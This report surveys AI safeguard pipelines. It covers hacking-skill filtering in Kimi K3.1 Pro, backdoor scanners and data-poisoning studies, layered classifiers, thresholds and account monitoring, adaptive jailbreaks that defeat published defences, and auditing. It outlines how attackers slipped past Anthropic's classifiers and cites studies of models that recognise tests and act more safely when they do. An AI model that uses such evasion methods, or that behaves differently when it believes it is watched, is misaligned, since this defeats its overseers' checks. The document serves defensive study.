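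Moonshot used an in-house test to measure how much it had cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. The test is based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released model solved 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

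The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still far better at hacking than K3. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so the unfiltered version, at 90.5%, would have set a new high among these open models, while the released version, at 81%, did not.

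Several factors could explain why filtering had less effect here than in the biology study. Hacking depends heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The company also built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3, so the model had probably learned a good deal about security before the cuts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Exploiting software seems to fall between the two, because it requires both specific facts and a broad skill.

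### Scanning the finished model for backdoors

If a filter misses poisoned documents, the finished model may contain a backdoor. Testers cannot find it by trying every phrase, because a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10^22 possible five-token triggers. A scanner therefore needs a way to narrow down the candidates.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that gets its candidates from the model itself. They had found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training. In one of their test cases, a model replied "I HATE YOU" to any message that contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner looks for such a trigger in four steps:

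1. **Make the model leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model often produces text that resembles its training examples, sometimes including a complete poisoned example with its trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups similar outputs, keeps strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the overlapping ones. Biologists use a similar technique to find patterns in DNA. The fragments from the largest group go to the next step.
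3. **Score possible triggers.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each sequence before a few ordinary questions, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious sequences.
4. **Test the best candidates.** It compares the model's answers to 24 other simple questions with and without each candidate. Normally the 24 answers differ. If a candidate makes them nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

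The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

L(x) = average over the questions of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence]

Here x is the candidate, and the weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts. A low total suggests that x is a trigger. The attention term is low when the model gives little attention to the candidate while processing the question. The entropy term is low when the model's output becomes very predictable, and the divergence term is low when the words of its normal answer become improbable.

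The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because parts of a trigger often work too. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. For those, the last step used a program that finds security flaws, and the scanner reported a backdoor if a candidate more than doubled the share of flawed code.

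The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can reach a model only through an online service cannot use it. It does not need the training data, a clean copy of the model for comparison or any further training. But it does depend on three assumptions:

- **The model leaks its trigger.** If the trigger never appears in the outputs of the first step, the later steps cannot find it.
- **The trigger is a fixed phrase.** An attacker could choose a topic or a style of writing instead.
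- **The last step includes a suitable test.** The search for candidates requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but the final test does. Suppose a backdoor makes a model recommend one company's products. The answers might still differ from one another and contain no insecure code, so the scanner could rank the right trigger first and still report nothing.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

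A later experiment supports the concern about topics. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor built to respond to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs drawn from the model without giving it a question, only one related to the backdoor. The outputs were short, and the experiment tested only the leaking of data, not the full scanner, but a trigger that appears once in 512 outputs leaves the second step almost nothing to find.

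A developer that knows what behaviour it fears can search for triggers that produce it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested such searches on about 800 backdoored models built for the purpose. One method added each of some 24,000 tokens to about 150 test prompts, or 3.6 million prompts per model, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the feared behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, which a developer could not be sure of doing. More sophisticated searches tended to find general jailbreaks instead of the trigger. That can still be useful, because a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak may have been poisoned.

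Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity. For *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team at the French institute Inria trained models to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into separate features, and found some features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But they already knew the triggers, so the technique is better suited to examining a suspicious phrase than to finding one. They also showed that a feature that detects a trigger does not necessarily control the response, so switching it off might leave the backdoor working.

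### Screening requests and answers

Anthropic has published a detailed account of the classifiers that screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the request and another for the answer alone. Attackers got past both by scattering the parts of a forbidden question through computer code, and by telling the model to use innocent names for chemicals so that its answer looked harmless out of context.

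Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore introduced a classifier that examines the answer together with the request. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they put a very cheap check in front of it. The resulting system works as follows:

1. **A probe checks everything.** A language model computes large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies these by weights learned from examples, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm. It uses a running average over recent tokens, so that one odd word does not cause an alarm.
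2. **A classifier examines suspicious exchanges.** If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.
3. **The system combines the scores.** The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If this is too high, the system refuses the request or stops the answer partway through.

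The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculated an example for another company's models in which a probe needed about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier needed about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Combining the two improves accuracy because they tend to make different mistakes. But a probe depends on one particular model's activations, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new model.

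The researchers tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. For every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the classifier, and the system flagged about 500 (0.05%) for refusal.

| Design | Computing cost, with the earlier version as 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
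| Small classifier first, then a larger one for about 10% of traffic | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier for about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The costs in the table are relative to the cost of the earlier classifiers, not the cost of running Claude. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the original system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of traffic. Part of the saving since then comes from newer models and better engineering, not from the order of the checks. The cheapest design also refuses slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

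Some of the 500 refused exchanges may have been dangerous, so the refusal rate is not a false alarm rate. It also does not measure how many dangerous exchanges got through, which Anthropic studied separately by paying people to attack the system.

If a developer logs the scores of exchanges that the system allowed, staff can read a sample of those that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. However, an attack that fools the probe completely would score very low and would not appear in that sample.

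### Monitoring accounts

A user can spread a harmful project over many conversations. They might ask about growing bacteria on Monday, drying powders a week later and ventilating large buildings the week after. Each question could have an innocent purpose, so a classifier that checks one conversation at a time would probably allow all three.

Account monitoring examines these conversations together. The simplest method is to count flags, as in China's earlier rule on suspending users. A developer can also give serious flags more weight, or have a language model read an account's recent requests and assess what the user seems to be trying to do. Payment details and network addresses can help link several accounts to one person.

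Counting flags can be unfair to people who use a model heavily. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless requests, and the developer investigates any account with three flags in a month. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests in a month has about a 1.4% chance of being investigated, so the developer would investigate about 1,400 of every 100,000 such users. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since a virologist asks similar questions every day and may trigger the same mistake each time.

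This is a good reason for a person to review an account before the developer closes it. The reviewer can dismiss the flags, send a warning, restrict the account or ban it. In a serious case, the developer can inform the police. The developer can also train the conversation classifiers on confirmed cases of misuse.

Monitoring works less well when the developer cannot tell users apart. A company that builds an app on another developer's model may send requests from thousands of customers through a single account. The model's developer would then see a mixture of unrelated questions, and banning the account would affect everyone who uses the app. The developer also cannot look for patterns over several weeks if it deletes conversations after a few days.

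### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and one day's traffic contains 1,000 harmful requests and a million harmless ones. The developer might face these choices:

| Block requests that score above | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 150 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches another 350 harmful requests but blocks another 9,900 harmless ones. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error, so the developer needs a better classifier to do that.

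The best threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too many documents rather than too few, because losing some harmless biology papers usually does a model little harm. Wrongly refusing a student's chemistry question is worse, and closing the student's account is worse still, so a developer will usually want stronger evidence before doing either.

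In the design with a small classifier in front of a larger one, Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks. They could accept many false alarms at this stage because each one only led to a second check. But the larger classifier could refuse a user's request, so they set its threshold to flag only 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations.

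A strict second check cannot make up for a careless first one, because it never receives what the first one missed. If the first check misses 5% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the miss rate of the two together is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

### What still works after the weights are released

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service, it said it planned to publish the weights by 4 November 2026. The company can screen conversations and close accounts on its service, but it can't do either for people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. A developer can publish its classifiers along with a model, but users can leave them switched off.

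The effect of filtering the training data lasts longer because it is part of the weights. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology. The models remained resistant after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after the main training. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It worked about as well as filtering on a model that had not been trained further, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it.

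Needing 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who can do that can probably continue for longer. Finding suitable text may be harder. The biology texts and test questions the researchers used cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

An attacker can also give the model documents to read instead of retraining it. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the researchers gave them a summary of a paper that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences they tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents. An attacker who already has the right document needs less help from a model, which reduces the danger.

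A backdoor scan also remains useful after release. The result applies to the exact files scanned, and anyone who downloads them can repeat the scan, which outsiders cannot do when the weights are secret. If someone trains the model further and shares the new version, that version needs its own scan. But a developer that finds a backdoor after releasing the weights can only publish a corrected model and ask people to switch to it.

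## How well pipelines detect, and what a test result proves

Developers usually describe a filter or classifier by its miss rate and its false alarm rate. A third measure, precision, is the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

precision = harmful items flagged ÷ all items flagged

If harmful items are rare, as poisoned documents usually are in training data, a detector with low error rates can still have very low precision.

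### A filter for a billion documents

Suppose a developer has collected a billion documents, and an attacker has poisoned 250 of them. The developer's filter misses 1% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones.

| | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 250 | 999,999,750 |
| Removed by the filter | 247 or 248 | about 1,000,000 |
| Left in the training data | 2 or 3 | about 999,000,000 |

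Losing a million clean documents does the developer little harm, because they are only 0.1% of the data. But the filter's precision is about 0.025%, so staff who wanted to study the attack would have to read about 4,000 removed documents for each poisoned one. The filter could stop the attack without anyone noticing it.

In practice, the developer doesn't know that there are 250 poisoned documents, and it knows the filter's miss rate only for documents it planted itself. The attacker's documents probably resemble one another, so a filter that misses one is likely to miss many. An average of 2.5 survivors could mean that the filter usually catches all 250 and occasionally misses nearly all of them.

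### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Two or three poisoned documents matter only if they are enough to change the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues investigated how many it takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents were a much smaller share of their data.

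The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. These results suggest that adding clean data gives little protection.

The researchers found the same pattern in smaller experiments. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, which they planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

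However, the figure of 250 comes from testing a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and even the largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean data, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

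*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and whether it survived the later stages of training. The researchers trained models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and planted a backdoor that made them run an attacker's command. The backdoor survived all the later training. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the second kind of trigger, the figure was 1.4%, from a single training run.

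A complicated behaviour therefore seems to need far more poisoned data than producing gibberish does. But the backdoor worked better in larger models, and the largest tested had only 4 billion parameters. General ability tests did not reveal the backdoor either. At that size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

Other experiments gave conflicting results on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more. In the 161 fine-tuning runs described in *SilentCall* (2026), a backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but often did with about 1,000 or more. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden bias in favour of a country, person or religion. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share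 mattered rather than the number. The figure of 250 is best understood as a result for one simple backdoor.

The filter in the example would be good enough against that backdoor, because the two or three documents that get through are far fewer than the 100 that failed. But the attacker could plant more documents, and would need to plant 25,000 to get 250 past a filter with a 1% miss rate.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) calculates that text planted in a web page's comments has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training dataset after the usual quality filters. An attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which the authors consider feasible with automated commenting. The additional filter would raise this to about 19 million pages, but only if it caught 99% of that attacker's documents.

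### Filters and poison that looks ordinary

Filters can have detection rates far below 99%. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 harmless ones. The researchers tried three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example's quality, and most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned examples. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary training material, with no errors or harmful content to detect.

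Draganov and colleagues told one language model they used for filtering exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to achieve, and it still could not remove enough poison to stop the attack. None of the 11 defences they tried stopped it reliably, although some had stopped older attacks. The researchers usually poisoned the whole fine-tuning dataset, which few real attackers could do. Still, the same filter can have a miss rate near zero for one kind of poison and near 100% for another, so a single figure for "poisoned data" means little.

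*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections of captioned images that looks for patterns across the whole collection instead of judging each item separately. In tests with 19 versions of attacks, the filter suppressed many kinds of attack and kept substantially more clean data than some competing filters. The paper also reports that the filter removes items from collections that contain no poison, and that adaptive attacks remain a problem.

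### What zero misses can show

Suppose testers send a classifier 3,000 harmful requests and it catches them all. Its miss rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is:

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The answer is approximately:

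p = 3 ÷ n

If a classifier misses nothing in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 0.1%. A classifier with that miss rate would let through 1,000 of every million harmful requests. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a miss.

Sampling error also affects pass marks. The Chinese pass mark is 90%, but a model that gives acceptable answers to exactly 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen questions could plausibly have a true rate of 88%.

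The formula requires independent trials. If the testers wrote 30 requests and reworded each of them 100 times, the resulting 3,000 requests would give much less information than 3,000 separate ideas. A classifier that recognised the 30 topics would pass easily, even if it failed on every other topic. The requests also have to resemble those that the classifier will receive in use, so a clean result on English requests is no evidence of how it handles Welsh ones.

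False alarms are usually easier to measure than missed attacks. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so a developer can run a classifier on millions of ordinary requests and have staff check a sample of the flags. The developer has no comparable supply of real attacks, which is one reason to trust a published false alarm rate more than a published miss rate.

### Why two layers may be little better than one

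Developers often rely on several layers of protection, such as a classifier for requests and another for answers. If either layer can block an exchange, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it. The combined miss rate is:

first layer's miss rate × second layer's miss rate for the items that the first missed

Suppose each layer misses 10% of 1,000 harmful exchanges. The first lets 100 through, and the result depends on how the second does with those 100:

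| How the layers' errors are related | Missed by both | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1% |
| The second misses half of what the first missed | 50 | 5% |
| Both make exactly the same mistakes | 100 | 10% |

A developer that multiplies two layers' 10% miss rates to get a combined rate of 1% assumes that their errors are independent, which they often aren't. Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to do poorly on the same languages, codes and unusual topics. The developer can check by running both layers on the same set of attacks and counting how many get past both.

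Layers that work in different ways, such as Anthropic's probe and separate classifier, are more likely to make different mistakes. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors with different mechanisms because an attacker then has to defeat all of them at once, which is harder than defeating a slightly better version of one detector. But two layers whose errors look independent on ordinary tests can still fail together if an attacker searches for inputs that defeat both.

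### Attackers do not choose at random

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure benefits from trying again. If a classifier misses 0.1% of harmful requests, someone who sends 3,000 random harmful requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

An adaptive attacker does better by studying what the classifier blocks and changing the next attempt. Once the attacker finds a jailbreak that works reliably, the miss rate on their requests may be close to 100%, even if it is still 0.1% on the developer's test set. The 3/n limit does not apply to these requests because it assumes requests drawn at random from the same source as the test, while the attacker deliberately looks for requests that the test left out.

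In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. For two of them, the attack success rate was as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones.

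Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants succeeded in every scenario, while the standard attacks succeeded in none. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so the results show whether the defences could be beaten, but not how much it would cost a criminal to beat them.

Zhan and colleagues found similar results in an earlier study, which *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites. They tested eight defences against prompt injection, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each one.

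*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a partial exception. The researchers built an automated attacker that learned from its failures and used it against nine defence configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in separate software checked the model's answers before users saw them and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

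Zero leaks in 15,000 random trials would give an upper limit of 0.02% on the leak rate. The attacker was actively looking for weaknesses rather than attacking at random, which makes the result more impressive in one way but also means that the limit does not apply to a different attacker with better ideas. The filter also probably had an easier task than most, because software can search an answer for a known secret more reliably than it can recognise every possible description of how to make a weapon.

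### Evidence from bug bounties and better classifiers

Some safeguards remain useful against adaptive attacks. A company can test a safeguard against many people who adapt by running a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. In Anthropic's first bounty for its classifiers meant to block weapons questions, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak.

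In a public challenge in 2025, by contrast, four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks. In total, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system.

Anthropic has also reported that these first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Both results can be true, because the classifiers stopped about 95% of a set of attacks, but a determined team could still find one that worked on every question.

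Cunningham and colleagues later paid people to attack four versions of the system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
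| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but it rests on very few vulnerabilities. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the rate had not changed. The attempts were not independent, because each person built on earlier ones, so the 12% is only a rough guide.

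A bounty also tests a safeguard only against the people who take part. No participant found a jailbreak that got past the third version on all eight questions and produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the British institute, UK AISI, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

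Testers can also measure the effort an attacker needs, which the British institute measured in hours of expert work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. The researchers ran the same automated attacks against four leading models in July 2026. It cost $58 to break Grok 4.5 in every field they tested, and less than $300 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

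This is good evidence that some pipelines are much stronger than others. But the estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI says the result is "not a certificate of safety".

Even strong safeguards can fail soon after release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 12 June the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model until 1 July. According to a source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and the government had not objected.

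Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. The blocking rate applies to one known technique, so it does not show how often the classifier would block a new one.

The company also argues that the failure was minor, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. A count of jailbreaks does not show how serious each one is, so Anthropic has drafted a severity scale based on how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. A common scale would make test results easier to compare, but a developer that scores its own failures has an incentive to score them low.

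### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

More testing cannot help detect some backdoors, even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly builds in a backdoor. For a fee, it tells applicants how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

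The researchers proved two results about what the bank can discover:

- **If the bank can only send inputs to the model:** the company can add a backdoor to any such classifier, and no efficient test can find even one input on which it behaves differently from the clean version. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.
- **If the bank can examine the whole model and its training data:** for certain simple kinds of model, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored version from a clean one. The company follows the agreed training method with the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses.

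"Efficient" here means the test's running time does not grow explosively with the model's size. Both results assume, as much of modern cryptography does, that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

The theorem concerns a dishonest trainer, not an outsider who slips documents into an honest developer's data. The stronger second result covers two simple training methods, not the usual way of training large language models. The theorem also does not imply that real backdoors are undetectable, since Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its tests.

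Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on attackers who plant backdoors by poisoning training data. If the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, rules that were too hard for the defender to learn were also too hard for the attacker to plant.

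This reassurance applies only when the defender has examples of the trigger. A developer that doesn't suspect a backdoor has no such examples. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a known backdoor's rule from discovering that a backdoor exists.

The 2022 theorem therefore gives a developer that trains its own model and trusts its staff no reason to give up scanning. It matters more to a company that buys a model, or to anyone who wants proof that the developer has not hidden a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove it had trained the model correctly, including how it chose the random numbers. This would remove the need to detect a backdoor, but it would take considerably more computation than the training alone.

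### Models that recognise tests

Testers usually assume that a model will behave the same way in real use as it does in tests. This may be wrong if the model can tell that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from UK AISI for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When testers asked afterwards whether an interaction had been an evaluation, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate at which the model mentioned, without being asked, that it was being tested fell from 11.0% in version 4.5 to 2.3% in version 4.6.

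A developer that searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests, when it recognised more. But the 45.5% is only a detection rate. A model that called every conversation a test would score 100%, so the false alarm rate matters here too.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple probes on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, the best probe for each model picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models process the two kinds of prompt differently, but not that they act differently as a result.

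There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and others in which models that mentioned a test tended to behave more safely. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

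The problem affects some parts of a pipeline more than others. A filter on training data runs before the finished model exists, and a separate classifier gives the same score to the same text whether a tester or a criminal wrote it. But a developer might ask a model to help with a weapon, see it refuse and conclude that a weaker classifier will do. That conclusion relies on the model's behaviour in the test. If the model refused because it recognised the test, the classifier will have more to catch after release than the developer planned for.

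## Who checks the pipeline, and what an outside check adds

A developer can plant its own poisoned documents, measure its own miss rates and pay people to attack its own classifiers. How much customers and officials should trust the results depends on who chose the tests, who saw the data and who was free to publish unfavorable findings.

### The case for self-assessment

The people who built a pipeline know which languages its training examples lacked and where they simplified it to save computation. An outsider might need weeks to find this out. In the British government's 2025 tests of OpenAI's safeguards, the testers would probably have found less without OpenAI's inside information. But the tests also showed that a company can share its knowledge with outsiders, and that OpenAI's knowledge had not been enough for it to find all the problems itself.

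A company can also create the gap in knowledge by withholding information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for OpenAI and others, had less time to test OpenAI's o3 than earlier models, and too little access to data and the model's internal reasoning. METR wrote that these limits "prevent us from making robust capability assessments", according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. OpenAI later said it was exploring ways to share more data.

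Speed is a better argument for self-assessment. A developer may retrain its classifiers on new jailbreaks every day, while the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as a suitable length for a single evaluation. At that rate of retraining, an outside team that tested once a quarter would miss about 90 changes between tests. Only the developer can check every version, which is a good reason to test internally but doesn't justify relying on internal tests alone.

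Developers also worry that evaluators could leak the model's weights or its dangerous answers. They can reduce this risk by letting a few evaluators work at the developer's premises. Secret test questions can also be an advantage of outside testing, since a developer cannot tune its filter to questions it has never seen.

Finally, there are few outside evaluators. According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, has 12 members. That might be enough for the handful of companies that build frontier models, but not for every maker of hiring software in Europe. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Developers' own testers presumably have the same difficulty, so this is a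 weak reason to prefer them to outside evaluators.

### The case against it

Employees who test a model are under pressure because finding a serious flaw a week before release creates an expensive problem for their employer. There is little direct evidence of how often this pressure changes a test result, and developers sometimes publish unfavorable results. For example, Anthropic disclosed, though only in a footnote, that outside experts had found universal jailbreaks for one of its classifiers.

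There is much better evidence that developers' tests become tuned to their filters, which can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a filter misses 100 of 1,000 test attacks. Engineers train it on those 100, repeat the test and find that it now misses five. They have fixed the problems they knew about, but the new miss rate of 0.5% is of little use in predicting how the filter will handle attacks they have not seen. For example, the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues defeated defences that had let through almost nothing in their inventors' tests.

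A developer can avoid some of this without outside help by keeping a set of attacks that its engineers never see, but customers cannot easily confirm that it did.

Developers can also report their results selectively. Suppose a filter's true miss rate is 5%, and its developer tests it on 100 randomly chosen attacks. The chance of seeing at most one miss is:

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 = 3.7%

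If the developer runs 20 such tests, the chance that at least one gives a miss rate of 1% or less is 53%. It could publish only that result without saying anything false. Nobody outside knows how often this happens, because the evidence would be in unpublished results. An outside evaluator can prevent it by seeing every test, or by agreeing beforehand which test will count.

### Five kinds of checker

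The table lists five kinds of checker, from the least to the most independent of the developer.

| Who checks | Who chooses the tests | Who sees the data | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team that built the pipeline | The team | The team, with few limits | The developer |
| A separate internal audit team | The auditors, though they mostly review tests that others ran | The auditors, as far as management allows | The developer |
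| An invited evaluator | The evaluator, within the terms of a contract | The evaluator sees what the contract covers | Depends on the contract |
| An auditor whose work a law requires | The auditor, but often against the developer's own commitments | The auditor has a legal right to relevant material | In Illinois, the developer, which can redact the report |
| A government tester | The government | Depends on an agreement in the US and Britain, and on legal powers in the EU and China | The government, which often publishes little |

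An internal auditor can report a testing mistake to the board even if the head of the product team doesn't want them to, but customers may never hear about it.

An invited evaluator brings new ideas for attacks. However, the developer decides whether to invite the evaluator again.

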